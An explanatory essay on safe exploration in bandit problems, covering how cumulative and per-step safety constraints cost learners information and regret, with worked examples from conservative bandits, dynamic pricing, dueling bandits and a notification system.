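# What safety constraints cost a learner in lost information

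## What a learner loses when a safety rule forbids a question

Safe exploration is the study of learning by trial and error when some trials may do harm. A doctor learns what a dose does by giving it to someone, and a shopkeeper learns what customers will pay by setting a price. A safety rule forbids some of these trials. Often the learner can still find the answer another way, but it takes longer. In other cases the learner never finds the answer, and remains as uncertain as it was at the start about whatever made the action look dangerous.

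The standard model is the bandit problem, named after the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. A learner faces several actions ("arms") whose average rewards it does not know. In each round it pulls one arm and sees the reward from that arm only. One such trial, with its outcome, is a query. Alon, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2015), in *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs*, give the example of a website that shows each visitor one of many advertisements. The owner learns whether the visitor clicked on that advertisement, but not whether she would have clicked on another.

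Jacko (2019), in *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*, traces the problem to Thompson, a Yale biostatistician who stated it in 1933 for medical treatment. Robbins, apparently unaware of this, formulated it again in 1952, and it got its name in 1956. It was already known to be difficult during the Second World War. The mathematician Peter Whittle recalled that someone suggested dropping it over Germany, "as the ultimate instrument of intellectual sabotage", because it had so drained Allied analysts.

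Learners are usually judged by their regret, the total reward they have lost compared with always taking the best allowed action. Without a safety rule, every action is allowed. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) gives the standard rates for good algorithms. In the worst case, regret grows roughly like the square root of the number of rounds T. For two actions whose average rewards differ by a fixed amount, it grows only like the logarithm of T. Constants aside, square-root growth means a loss of 100 units after 10,000 rounds and 1,000 after a million, so the average loss per round falls from 0.01 to 0.001. If regret grows in proportion to T, the average loss per round never falls, because the learner keeps making the same mistake.

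To do better, a learner has to know how reliable its averages are. A confidence bound is an upper or lower limit on an unknown quantity, calculated from data, with a stated probability of error. If a treatment has worked for 60 patients out of 100, the true success rate lies between about 50% and 70%, with a 5% chance of error. With 6,000 successes out of 10,000, the range narrows to between 59% and 61%. *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control* (Keskin and Zeevi, 2017) credits Lai and Robbins (1985) with using upper bounds to decide when to explore. In the simplest version, the learner pulls whichever arm has the highest upper bound. That arm is either good or poorly known, so the learner does not abandon an arm merely because it had an unlucky start.

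A cautious learner treats an action as safe only when the upper bound on its harm is below the limit. An action with no data fails that test, even if it is harmless.

### Rules on the total and rules on every step

In *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024) assume that the learner already knows one safe action, a baseline it can start from and always return to. They call this knowledge "absolutely necessary" because their safety rule applies from the first round, when the learner has observed nothing.

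A cumulative constraint applies to the running total, so gains on safe rounds can offset losses on risky ones. In *Conservative Bandits*, Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) model a company that wants to try new strategies while always keeping its revenue above a fixed baseline. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) requires the total reward at every step to be at least 1 − α of what the default arm would have earned by then. With α = 0.1, a website must earn at least 90% of what its default would have earned, and the amount it can risk grows with each day it uses the default.

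A per-step constraint is a rule that every action must meet, whatever happened before. In the model of Pacchiano and colleagues, each action has an unknown expected cost, which must stay below a known threshold in every round. For instance, a drug that relieves a symptom must not have too many side effects, and a long record of safe prescriptions does not permit a risky one. *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (2019) requires the expected reward in every round to exceed a safety threshold with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the largest risk the learner will accept. With δ = 0.05, such a rule could be "no action with more than a 5% chance of harm".

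### What one trial is worth

The value of information is how much better a decision-maker can expect to do with the information than without it. A per-step safety rule can reduce that value, as a small example shows.

A learner can choose between a known option, which gives a reward of 0 on every use, and an untried one. The untried option has a 0.8 probability of being good, with a reward of +1 on every use, and a 0.2 probability of being bad, with a reward of −10 on every use. One trial reveals which it is. Without a trial, the untried option has an expected reward of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2 per use, so a learner who had to choose permanently would stay with the known option and get 0.

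Suppose instead that the learner can try the new option once and then decide whether to keep using it, with N uses in all. The trial has an expected value of −1.2. With probability 0.8 it shows that the option is good, and each of the remaining N − 1 uses yields 1. Otherwise the learner returns to the known option. The expected total is −1.2 + 0.8(N − 1) = 0.8N − 2. This is −0.4 for two uses and +0.4 for three, so testing is worthwhile from N = 3. At N = 100 the expected total is 78.

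The 5% rule forbids trying the unknown option because its chance of harm is 20%. The learner is left with the known option, which returns 0 as expected and gives no information about the other one. The estimated chance of harm therefore stays at 20%, however many rounds pass. In four cases out of five, the unknown option is harmless, and the rule would allow it if the learner could find that out.

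The rule can still be sensible. If the bad outcome does harm H instead of 10, testing is worth 0.8N − 0.2H, which is positive only when N exceeds H/4. For a harm of 1,000, that means more than 250 uses. This also assumes that the learner can avoid further harm after one bad result. If it cannot, and a bad trial does harm of 10 in that round and every later one, the test is worth 0.8N − 2N = −1.2N, which is negative for every N and gets worse as the horizon lengthens. A ban can therefore be right for an agent that cannot undo its mistakes, however much there was to learn, though testing would still be worthwhile if the lasting damage were less than 4 a round.

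### Two worlds with the same record

A general argument explains why the belief stayed at 0.2, and impossibility results about safe learning rest on it. Suppose two possible worlds, A and B, differ only in what the forbidden actions would do, so that every permitted query has the same outcomes with the same probabilities in both. The learner's first choice cannot depend on which world it is in, since it has seen nothing yet. The outcome of that choice has the same distribution in both worlds, so the second choice does too, and so on through every later round. The whole record of choices and outcomes therefore has the same distribution in A as in B.

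However the learner interprets the record, it will answer "A" with the same probability p in both worlds. It is then wrong with probability 1 − p in world A and p in world B. These add up to 1, so in at least one world the learner is wrong at least half the time. This is true for any algorithm and any number of rounds of permitted data.

Alon and colleagues prove a result of this kind as a lower bound, meaning a proof that no algorithm can do better than a stated amount on every problem of a given kind. In their setting, a graph shows which actions reveal the losses of which others. If no action, including X itself, reveals the loss of some action X, then every algorithm has regret of at least T/4 over T rounds on some problem. Suppose X loses either 0 in every round or 1 in every round, with equal probability, and every other action always loses ½. Averaged over the two cases, the learner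 loses ½ a round whatever it plays, because it can't find out which case it is in. The best action is X in the first case, losing 0, and any other action in the second, losing ½, for an average of ¼. The difference of ¼ a round adds up to T/4. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) classifies a related family of problems and calls the corresponding class "hopeless".

A learner can also lose sight of an outcome with almost no increase in regret. Alon and colleagues imagine a police officer who picks a place to stand each day. Criminals leave when they see him, so he never learns whether he prevented a crime, but an evening report lists the crimes everywhere else. He observes every outcome except that of his own choice, and his regret still grows only like the square root of T. When the learner must take an action that always incurs a loss to observe any outcome,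 regret grows like T to the power ⅔. Over a million rounds, again ignoring constants, regret is about 1,000 in the first case and 10,000 in the second, compared with 250,000 for the unobservable action. Regret therefore depends heavily on whether some permitted action gives information about the forbidden one.

Two possible worlds may also look the same under one action but differ under nearby ones. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) describes a seller who knows that one of two demand curves is right. A customer buys at price p with probability 1.4 − 0.9p under the first curve and 0.8 − 0.3p under the second. Both give 0.5 at a price of 1, so a seller who always charges 1 sees half the customers buy whichever curve is right, and Bayes' rule leaves the seller's belief unchanged. The best price is about 0.78 under the first curve and 1.33 under the second.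 The seller therefore loses about 8% of the attainable revenue if the first curve is right, or 6% if the second is, and never learns which one is.

At a price of 1.05 the predictions differ slightly, at 45.5% and 48.5%. By the usual sample-size formula, telling them apart with a 5% chance of error either way takes about 3,000 customers. At 1.5 the predictions are 5% and 35%, and about 15 customers are enough. A rule that kept the price within 5% of 1 would therefore delay the answer by thousands of customers, and fixing the price at 1 would prevent the learner from getting it at all.

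### Learners that stop by themselves

Safety rules don't cause all such ignorance, because learners without them can also stop exploring. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) recall the classic case in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*. A greedy learner always takes the arm with the best average so far. Suppose it starts by trying each of two arms once, and the better arm fails while the worse one succeeds. The better arm's average is now 0 and the other's will stay above 0, so the learner never tries the better arm again. If the arms succeed 60% and 50% of the time, this happens with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

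Their theorem shows how common this problem is. They define a decoy as an alternative world in which an inferior arm would be the best one, yet has exactly the same average reward as in the true world. If the set of possible worlds is finite and includes a decoy, a greedy learner that starts with one sample per arm has a positive, though perhaps very small, probability of getting stuck on the inferior arm forever. If there is no decoy, its regret grows only logarithmically. The two-worlds argument explains the failure here too, except that the learner's own greedy choices, rather than a safety rule, keep it from exploring.

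A little exploration does not prevent this. Banihashem and colleagues model a stream of users who see all earlier results, make a few choices each, and explore only as far as it helps their own later choices. In their main model, with two arms and a small penalty per try, users always have a positive probability of giving up on the better arm after a limited number of tries. Expected regret therefore grows linearly for any fixed number of choices per user.

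Greedy learners are short-sighted, and in 1952 Robbins proposed scheduling some trials in advance and carrying them out whatever the averages look like. Rothschild's result is harder to dismiss because it concerns a learner that plans perfectly. *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (1974) considers a seller with unknown demand and a finite set of prices, who maximises profit over an endless future but gives later profit less weight. Even under the optimal policy, the seller may settle on the wrong price for good. Rothschild called this incomplete learning, as Keskin and Zeevi report.

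Discounting can keep a learner from ever testing an option, even when no rule forbids it, as the earlier example shows. Suppose each round counts β times as much as the one before, with β below 1. An endless future is then worth only 1/(1 − β) rounds, and the test is worth 0.8/(1 − β) − 2, which is negative whenever β is below 0.6. Such a learner rightly keeps to the known option forever, and its belief stays at 0.2. More patient learners can also settle on the worse arm when outcomes are noisy, because a run of bad luck can lower their estimate of the better arm until another trial is no longer worthwhile. *Choosing a Good Toolkit II* (Francetich and Kreps, 2023) states that when arms carry no information about one another, a learner that discounts the future always has a positive probability of optimally settling on an inferior arm.

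Later economists studied how far this extends beyond a short list of prices. Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, found that under general conditions a learner's beliefs settle, but not always on the truth, and that complete learning is optimal only in some cases. Aghion, Bolton and colleagues (1991), in *Optimal Learning by Experimentation*, found that whether the learner ever reaches the true maximum depends crucially on local properties of the payoff, such as smoothness. This matters for safety because a cautious rule often permits only small steps away from a familiar action.

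A safety rule is therefore fairly judged against the best unconstrained learner, not against full knowledge, because that learner would also have given something up to run its trials and might also have stopped early. The table gives expected totals for the example with the known and the untried option.

| Harm per bad use | Uses | Knows the answer in advance | Free to test | Forbidden to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
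| 10 | 2 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | 80 | 78 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 800 | 600 | 0 |

With a harm of 10 and a hundred uses, the learner loses 78 from the ban rather than 80, because finding out would have taken away 2 on average. If the harm is 1,000 instead, the learner loses nothing from the ban, since a sensible learner would have declined the test anyway.

### What decides the size of the loss

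Permitted queries may reveal nothing about forbidden ones, as in the worked example, or nearly everything, as with the police officer's evening report. Most practical cases fall somewhere in between, and learning about forbidden actions from permitted ones usually requires an assumption about how they are related, for example that a slightly larger dose acts much like the present one. Doctors rely on a similar assumption when they raise the dose step by step in first trials of cancer drugs. The assumption lets a learner use permitted data as evidence about actions nobody has tried, but that evidence may be misleading if the assumption is false.

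A ban can also be temporary. Under a cumulative constraint, the reward from ordinary actions builds up a margin for risk, so a trial that was too risky in the first week may be allowed in the tenth. A per-step rule is as strict in round 10,000 as in round 1, so only new information can make a forbidden action permissible.

That information may come from another source, such as a simulator, an animal study, or the records of people who took the risk for their own reasons. The two-worlds argument holds only if all the data look the same in both worlds, so outside evidence that differs even slightly between them weakens it.

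Finally, the loss depends on whether people will use the untried option anyway. If nobody ever does, the only loss from ignorance is the forgone gain. But a rule against testing does not always stop use. Pregnant women, for example, take some medicines that no trial has tested in pregnant women. Suppose a hundred people will each use the untried option once regardless, and nobody records the results. The expected total is 100 × −1.2, or −120. If one person instead tried it in a monitored trial and the other ninety-nine followed the result, the expected total would be +78. In the bad case, which has a probability of one in five, the trial would reduce the number of people harmed from a hundred to one.

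## A website that must keep nine tenths of its revenue

Wu and colleagues illustrate the cumulative constraint with an invented company, Zonlex, which earns a little money from every click on its landing page. Its engineers have refined the page for years, but the manager suspects that some alternative would earn much more. A bandit algorithm could find it, but such algorithms experiment wildly at first, and Zonlex needs cash for its daily operations. So at every point, its total revenue must be at least 90% of what the old page would have earned by then.

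The usual practice is an A/B test, which shows new pages to a small share of visitors. If 10% of visitors see new pages and none of them clicks, Zonlex still earns 90% of its usual revenue. But the manager has to decide when to stop. If the two best pages are nearly equal, finding the better one takes a long time, and a test that ends early may miss the improvement. Wu and colleagues look for an algorithm that decides round by round instead.

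### The budget

There are K new pages and one old page, the default. Each has an average reward between 0 and 1, and the learner knows only the old page's average, μ₀. After any number of rounds t, the expected total reward must be at least (1 − α)μ₀t. The budget is the amount by which the total exceeds this minimum.

With μ₀ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, the minimum rises by 0.45 a round. The old page earns 0.5, so each default round adds 0.05 to the budget. A worthless page earns nothing, so showing it once reduces the budget by 0.45, the amount that nine default rounds add. Most pages reduce it by less than that. Showing a page with an average of 0.4 uses up what one default round adds, and a page with an average of 0.6 adds 0.15 to the budget each time.

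The learner can't calculate the true budget, because it doesn't know what the new pages earn. The algorithm that Wu and colleagues propose, Conservative UCB, uses a lower confidence bound instead. In every round it does the following:

1. It calculates each new page's average so far and puts a confidence interval around it.
2. It picks the page with the highest upper bound, as an ordinary upper-confidence-bound (UCB) algorithm would.
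3. It works out a lower bound on what the budget would be after showing that page. The old page counts at its known average. Every showing of a new page, past or present, counts at that page's current lower bound, or at zero if the bound is negative.
4. If the result is zero or more, it shows the new page. Otherwise it shows the old one.

At the start, every new page has a lower bound of zero, so the learner has to treat each one as worthless. It shows the old page nine times, tests a new page in round 10, then shows the old page for another nine rounds and tests again in round 20. In general, it can test in a share α of the rounds, however bad the new pages are. This is the same as the manager's 10% test until a page has a long enough record for its lower bound to rise above zero. The learner then revalues all earlier showings of that page, which increases the budget without more showings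 of the old page.

How long that takes depends on the noise. In their simulations, Wu and colleagues use an old page with an average of 0.5, one new page with 0.6 and three with 0.4. Under the sharper of their two formulas for confidence intervals, with 10,000 rounds and an error probability of 1 in 10,000, the best page needs about 48 showings before its lower bound is above zero. If every observed average equaled its true value, the learner would by then have shown each of the worse pages about 27 times. These roughly 130 tests take 1,300 rounds if one round in ten is a test.

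Over those rounds the learner loses about 115 by showing the old page instead of the best one, and another 16 on the bad pages. A learner without the rule would have lost only the 16 and finished the same tests in 130 rounds.

### Adding to the regret or multiplying it

Wu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, Conservative UCB keeps to the rule in every round and has regret of order √(nKL) + KL/(αμ₀). Here n is the number of rounds, K is the number of new pages, and L is a factor that grows only logarithmically with n. Ordinary UCB has regret of order √(nKL), so the rule adds KL/(αμ₀), which also grows only logarithmically with n. The order of the regret stays the same if the learner has to estimate μ₀ along the way.

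The added term stays small because the new pages can reduce the budget by only a limited amount. A page that earns less than the minimum reduces it with every showing, but the page's upper bound falls and the learner abandons it after at most about 4L/Δ² showings, where Δ is how far the page falls short of the best one. A page that earns more than the minimum adds to the budget in proportion to its number of showings, while the uncertainty about its total grows only as the square root of that number. Eventually the gain exceeds the uncertainty, and the learner no longer needs the old page's revenue to offset tests.

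The obvious alternative, which Wu and colleagues call BudgetFirst, is to do all the saving first. It shows the old page until the budget could cover the worst regret ordinary UCB might have over the whole horizon, then runs UCB. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that regret is √(Kn), or 200 for four new pages and 10,000 rounds. At 0.05 a round, the learner saves for 4,000 rounds before its first test. BudgetFirst therefore multiplies the regret bound of ordinary UCB by 1/(αμ₀), which is 20 here, while Conservative UCB adds K/(αμ₀), or 80. Over a million rounds, the bounds would be of order 40,000 for BudgetFirst and about 2,080 for Conservative UCB.

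This comparison understates how well saving first can work, because BudgetFirst saves far more than it needs, as Yang, Wu and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose m rounds of testing have a regret of at most c√m, and the old page falls short of the best one by Δ₀. The total revenue from those rounds is then at most c√m − (αμ₀ + Δ₀)m below the minimum. This bound rises at first and then falls, because the learner soon finds pages that earn more than the minimum. It never exceeds c²/(4(αμ₀ + Δ₀)), however long the horizon.

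With c = 2 (the square root of K) and Δ₀ = 0.1, the budget is 6.7, which the learner can save in about 130 rounds instead of 4,000. It has to know Δ₀ in advance to set this target. If it doesn't, it can decide each round whether to explore, as Conservative UCB does, and Yang and colleagues show that this raises the regret by only a constant factor.

### No algorithm avoids the penalty

Wu and colleagues also prove a lower bound. It covers every algorithm whose expected total after n rounds is at least (1 − α)μ₀n, whatever the new pages earn. The rewards have normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, and μ₀ must not be too close to 0 or 1. To be exact, both μ₀ and 1 − μ₀ must be at least √(K/n) times the larger of 1/(2√α) and √(e + ½), which is about 1.8. Then, for some set of average rewards, the expected regret is at least the larger of two amounts:

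- √(Kn)/√(16e + 8), which any learner pays, with or without the rule;
- K/((16e + 8)αμ₀), which comes from the rule.

The constant 16e + 8 is about 51.5. The table gives both amounts for K = 4, n = 10,000 and μ₀ = 0.5, where the conditions hold for any α down to 0.0004.

| α | Loss allowed over 10,000 rounds | Default rounds to pay for one worthless showing | Least regret from learning | Least regret from the rule |
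|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 500 | 9 | 28 | 1.6 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 99 | 28 | 16 |
| 0.005 | 25 | 199 | 28 | 31 |
| 0.002 | 10 | 499 | 28 | 78 |

At α = 0.1, the unavoidable loss from the rule is small compared with the loss from ordinary learning, and it becomes the larger of the two only when α falls below about 0.006. Both losses are minimums, and real algorithms lose more. In the example above, the learner had already lost about 130 in its first 1,300 rounds.

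The proof bounds how much revenue the learner must lose to find out whether any new page is better than the old one. In one case, every new page is worse than the old one by Δ. In each of K other cases, a different new page is better than the old one by Δ. The learner can detect this only by showing that page, and needs to show it at least about 1/(4Δ²) times. If no new page is better, each showing loses Δ, so checking all K pages loses at least about K/(4Δ). The rule allows a total loss of αμ₀n.

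With α = 0.002, the allowance is 10. For Δ = 0.1, the learner needs to show each page 25 times, or 100 showings in all, which uses the whole allowance. For any smaller Δ, checking every page would exceed it. A learner that can't check every page within the allowance will, in some world, miss a page that earns 0.1 more per round, or 1,000 over the whole period. The proven loss is at least 78, after accounting for partial checking and luck.

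By the same argument, if α = 20/n, regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds n, as it does when the learner can't test at all. The allowance is 10 for both ten thousand rounds and a million, while the lower bound on regret is about 0.0078n, or 78 in the first case and 7,800 in the second. If α shrinks more slowly, like n to the power −a with a between 0 and 1, the penalty can grow like n to the power a. At a = ½ it grows as fast as the regret from ordinary learning.

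Yang and colleagues later found a more exact expression for the penalty, KΔ₀/(αμ₀(αμ₀ + Δ₀)), and proved it correct up to constants and logarithms. Unlike K/(αμ₀), it accounts for how close the old page is to the best one. When the old page is nearly the best, the learner loses almost nothing by showing it, so the penalty almost disappears. With α = 0.1 and μ₀ = 0.5, the penalty is two thirds of K/(αμ₀) when Δ₀ is 0.1, and one sixth when Δ₀ is 0.01. The lower bound of Wu and colleagues applies when the old page is a poor fallback.

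In the simulations, each point is an average over about 4,000 runs. With α fixed at 0.1, the average regret of Conservative UCB came close to that of ordinary UCB as the horizon lengthened. With the horizon fixed at 10,000 rounds, its regret rose as α approached zero. Wu and colleagues also ran Unbalanced MOSS, an earlier algorithm by Lattimore that has to meet the minimum only in the last round. It had very low regret but broke the rule in early rounds. The low regret is a little surprising because the lower bound also uses only the last round's total, so relaxing the rule in earlier rounds can't improve the worst case. In ordinary cases, the freedom to test early evidently reduces regret a lot.

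### When an opponent sets the rewards

So far each page has had a fixed average reward. In the adversarial version of the problem, an opponent who knows the learner's strategy sets the reward of every new page in every round, and the learner can protect itself only by choosing at random. The old page's reward is still μ₀. Wu and colleagues take a standard algorithm for this setting and switch to the old page whenever a reward of zero would break the rule. This ensures that the rule always holds, but the penalty is of order KL²/(αμ₀)² instead of KL/(αμ₀). In the running example, 1/(αμ₀) is 20 and its square is 400. They left open whether the larger penalty comes from the algorithm, the proof or the problem itself.

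Later work has settled a related case, in which the learner may fall behind the baseline by only a fixed amount, however many rounds it plays. Lattimore showed in 2015 that this limit is too strict if the baseline is a single action, because the learner's regret against the other actions can then grow in proportion to the number of rounds. *Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) shows that a learner can avoid this growth when the baseline is random and plays every action with probability at least q. Over T rounds, its learner loses at most 1 to the baseline in expectation, and its regret against the best action grows like √T/q, ignoring logarithmic factors.

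At first the algorithm almost always follows the baseline. Whenever the baseline seems to be doing badly, the algorithm doubles the weight on its own choices, and the gains it has already made over the baseline cover the added risk. Suppose a website's standing policy shows the old page to 90% of visitors and each of four new pages to 2.5%, so the learner gets information about every page even while following the baseline. Then q is 0.025 and the regret is of order 40√T. Müller and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better than order √(T/q), which is about 6√T here.

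Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm*, extend this to choices made of several parts, such as a route made of road segments, where the learner sees the loss on each segment it uses. The baseline has to use every segment sometimes, but not every route. If the baseline takes segments 1 and 2 on half the days and segments 2 and 3 on the others, the learner can work out the loss on a route made of 1 and 3 without ever taking it. Their algorithm doesn't need to know the horizon, and its expected loss relative to the baseline grows only logarithmically. They show that if the baseline doesn't cover every segment, keeping that loss logarithmic can force regret of order T/log T, nearly proportional to time.

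Neither result determines how large the penalty of Wu and colleagues has to be, because both concern losses that stay constant or nearly constant, while under a percentage rule the allowed loss grows with every round.

### Fallback rounds that teach nothing

Each round that shows the old page adds to the budget, but in the basic problem it gives no information about the new pages. Later algorithms reduce the number of these rounds or are designed to learn from them.

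*A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* shortens the saving period by counting the money actually received instead of estimating it from a lower bound on the average, which usually gives a smaller figure. The learner tests a page only if a reward of zero would still leave the total above the minimum. The total therefore never falls below the minimum, and the regret this adds does not depend on the horizon. The method is meant for owners who can't accept even a small chance of failure, such as a start-up with debts to pay.

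Some of the waiting comes from the rule itself, and some from the learner's uncertainty about whether it is following the rule. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) separates the two causes by comparing a conservative learner with an imaginary one that can check the rule exactly.

The learner can also gain information from fallback rounds if pages have features in common. In *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016), the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the visitor and the page, with unknown weights. Under this linking assumption, what one page earns is evidence about other pages with similar features. But data from the baseline may determine the weights only in the directions in which the baseline varies. If the old page has never shown a video, years of records can give an excellent estimate of its revenue but no estimate of how much a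 video would add.

*Conservative Contextual Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2025) drops the linear assumption. It uses costs instead of rewards, so the learner's total cost must stay below 1 + α times the baseline's. A neural network predicts the cost of each option, and the learner chooses at random, giving less weight to options with higher predicted costs. Before acting, the learner adds up the predicted costs of its own choices so far, the known costs of its baseline rounds and a margin for the network's errors. If the sum is too high, it takes the baseline action. Ignoring logarithmic factors, regret is of order √(KT) + K/α, so the penalty for the constraint is still an added term. The network trains only on rounds where the learner made its own choice, so it learns nothing from the baseline rounds. On real-world data, the algorithms did better than earlier conservative ones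 while satisfying the constraint.

The problem is worse when the feedback consists of comparisons. In a dueling bandit, the learner shows a user two items and sees only which one the user prefers, which is the same kind of feedback developers use to fine-tune language models. When the learner is too uncertain to show anything else safely, the obvious fallback is to show the baseline item twice. But the user's choice between identical items is random, so the learner gains no information from it.

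Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2026), in *Conservative Dueling Bandits*, avoid this by pairing the baseline with whichever promising item the learner would learn most from. Their rule judges each pair by its better item, so any pair that includes the baseline is safe. They also had to replace the linear algorithm's safety check. Comparisons reveal only differences in quality, so a learner may never find out how good the items are overall. The old check may then never confirm that the learner's choices are safe, and regret can grow in proportion to time. The new check uses only differences. The rule again adds a term to the regret, and for linear utilities this term does not grow with the horizon.

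Each algorithm ran for 10,000 rounds on 50 random problems. In the linear experiment, the learner had to keep at least 95% of the baseline's cumulative score. Without this rule, the learner's average score fell to 84% of the baseline's and stayed below the limit for about the first 100 rounds. The conservative version never fell below 99%, but its regret was 1.39 times that of the learner without the rule. Always choosing the baseline would have led to 3.5 times the conservative version's regret.

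In the experiment with more general utilities, the limit was 98%. The learner without the rule started at 86% and took about 190 rounds to reach the limit. The conservative learner was always above the baseline but had 2.69 times the regret. The extra regret came mainly from tight limits. With a limit of 95% or less, the conservative learner did at least as well as the other.

Deb and colleagues tuned the algorithms behind these ratios beyond what their theorems cover, so the safety observed in the experiments isn't guaranteed. Nobody has yet proved a lower bound for this setting. The rule is also fairly weak, because a user may see one very poor item as long as the other is good.

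### Naming the best page before the budget runs out

A company may care more about choosing the right page at the end of the test than about revenue during it. *SHPRR* (Nouli, Sentenac and Schiffer, 2026) gives the learner a fixed regret budget and a maximum number of trials, after which it must name the best option. Each trial reduces the budget by the baseline's average reward minus the reward received. The learner can't play the baseline in this version, so it can refill the budget only by finding options that do better than the baseline.

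The new algorithm builds on Sequential Halving, which tries all remaining options equally often, drops the worse half and repeats. The early rounds lose the most revenue. With the four new pages from the simulation and a baseline of 0.5, an average trial at first earns 0.05 less than the baseline. Once the learner has dropped two of the bad pages, the remaining two average 0.5, so trials lose nothing on average. The new algorithm therefore reserves more of the budget for the early rounds.

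In one artificial test, the new method identified the best option in 93% of runs, compared with 53% for a version that divides the budget equally. Its best rate was 53% with captions from a *New Yorker* contest and 72% with data on advertising campaigns. It did less well than an older method when a single option stood out from otherwise equal ones, identifying the best option in about 90% of runs, compared with 99.8% for the older method.

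In another test on the advertising data, the baseline was as good as the best campaign, so no campaign could refill the budget on average. Even with the largest budget, the algorithm named the right campaign in only 77% of runs. In the other runs, it had no later rounds in which to correct its mistake.

### When the delay becomes permanent

For Zonlex, the rule mostly delays information. Even if the learner must count every new page as worthless, it can test in a share α of the rounds, so getting its answers takes at most about 1/α times as long as it would without the rule. Zonlex misses the extra revenue a better page would have earned in the meantime, but the learner's own later tests supply the missing information. Under a per-step rule, surplus revenue from earlier rounds could not offset the possible losses from these tests.

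The delay is permanent if the learner can never build up a budget. With α = 0, the old page adds nothing to the budget, so the learner never runs its first test. With a fixed total allowance, the learner can reliably find only large improvements, however long it waits. A deadline has the same effect. Zonlex plans only five years ahead and has 10,000 rounds, but at α = 0.01 the 130 tests in the simulated example would take about 13,000.

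Returning to the old page may also fail to restore the old revenue. The bandit model assumes that a bad page does harm only in the round in which it appears, but visitors who leave because of it may not come back. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) studies problems in which actions change the learner's state. In these problems, returning to the baseline may not rebuild the budget at once, and from some states it is hard to recover good performance even by following the baseline. The learner has to be more careful before it first departs from the baseline, because it can no longer count on the baseline to make up for a mistake.

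## A notification system with a limit on harm at every step

Pacchiano and colleagues explain a per-step constraint with the example of a company that sends notifications to its app's users. Good notifications bring people back, but some users get tired of them and opt out. The company wants as much engagement as possible, but every choice it makes must keep the expected opt-out rate below a limit.

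Suppose the current notifications, the baseline, lead half of users to open the app on a given day, and 1% of users opt out. The limit on opt-outs is 2%. The safety gap is the limit minus the baseline's harm, here 0.01. Because the limit applies at every step, the company, unlike Zonlex, can't save up a budget for riskier tests.

### When nothing connects the notifications

Pacchiano and colleagues point out that the task is impossible if the notifications' opt-out rates are unrelated to one another. The only way to learn a new notification's opt-out rate is then to send it, which may break the rule. Sending the baseline again improves only the estimate of the baseline's own rate.

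Suppose, as in the two-worlds argument, that a new notification has an opt-out rate of 1% in world A and 50% in world B, and that the learner may break the rule with a probability of at most 5%. The learner is equally likely to try the notification in both worlds. Trying it in world B breaks the rule, so the learner can try it with a probability of at most 5% in either world. In world A, where the notification is harmless, the learner therefore has at least a 95% chance of never trying it. If the notification would have raised engagement there from 0.5 to 0.7, the learner loses at least 0.19 in engagement per round on average, or 47,500 over 250,000 rounds.

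The learner can still try the new notification if the limit applies to the expected opt-out rate of a random choice between notifications, rather than to each notification. For example, it could send the new notification with a probability of 1% and the baseline otherwise. Even if everyone who gets the new one opts out, the expected rate is 0.99 × 1% + 1% × 100% = 1.99%, which is within the limit. The learner can then raise the probability as it gathers data. For K unrelated actions over T rounds, Pacchiano and colleagues prove a regret bound of order (1 + (1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀))·√(KT), ignoring logarithmic factors, where r₀ is the baseline's reward, c₀ is its harm and τ is the limit.

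The lottery solves an easier problem than protecting each user, because it is safe only on average. A user who draws the new notification bears its whole risk. That may be acceptable for an app, but if the lottery assigned an untested drug, a patient who drew it would get little protection from the fact that 99 others didn't.

### Small steps from the baseline

The alternative is to keep the rule for every action and assume that actions are related. In a linear model, engagement and the opt-out rate are both weighted sums of d features of an action, such as how many reminders, offers and news items a user gets. If the baseline sends one message a day and a new schedule sends five, a schedule of two a day is a quarter of the way from the baseline to the new schedule, and its opt-out rate is a quarter of the way between theirs.

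Pacchiano and colleagues require every action on the straight line between the baseline and any other action to be available, so the learner can test a mixture of the baseline and the new schedule. At first, the learner can't rule out that the new schedule would make everyone opt out, so it can move only about 1% of the way from the baseline to the new schedule, which means one extra message every 25 days.

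Such a small step changes the opt-out rate by only 1% of the full difference, while the random variation stays about the same. Since errors shrink with the square root of the number of trials, the learner needs about 10,000 times as many trials as it would if it could test the whole schedule.

Progress speeds up over time because longer steps give stronger signals, which narrow the uncertainty about the new schedule's opt-out rate and allow still longer steps. If the data show that rate to within w either way, and the schedule is within the limit, the learner can move at least a fraction g/(g + 2w) of the way to it, where g is the safety gap. With a gap of one percentage point, this is 5% when w is ten points, 33% when w is one point and 83% when w is a tenth of a point. If the new schedule's true rate is 1.5%, the learner can adopt it fully once w is a quarter of a point, but if the true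 rate is exactly at the 2% limit, the learner gets ever closer and may never get all the way.

### Optimistic about reward, pessimistic about harm

The algorithm that Pacchiano and colleagues propose for this problem is called LC-LUCB. In every round it does the following:

1. It estimates the weights for reward and for harm from all earlier rounds, and puts a confidence set around each estimate. It already knows the harm of the baseline, so it has to estimate harm only in directions that lead away from the baseline.
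2. For each action, it calculates the greatest harm that the data still allow, and rules out the action if this exceeds the limit. The baseline always remains.
3. For each remaining action, it calculates the highest reward that the data still allow, and takes the action for which this is highest.

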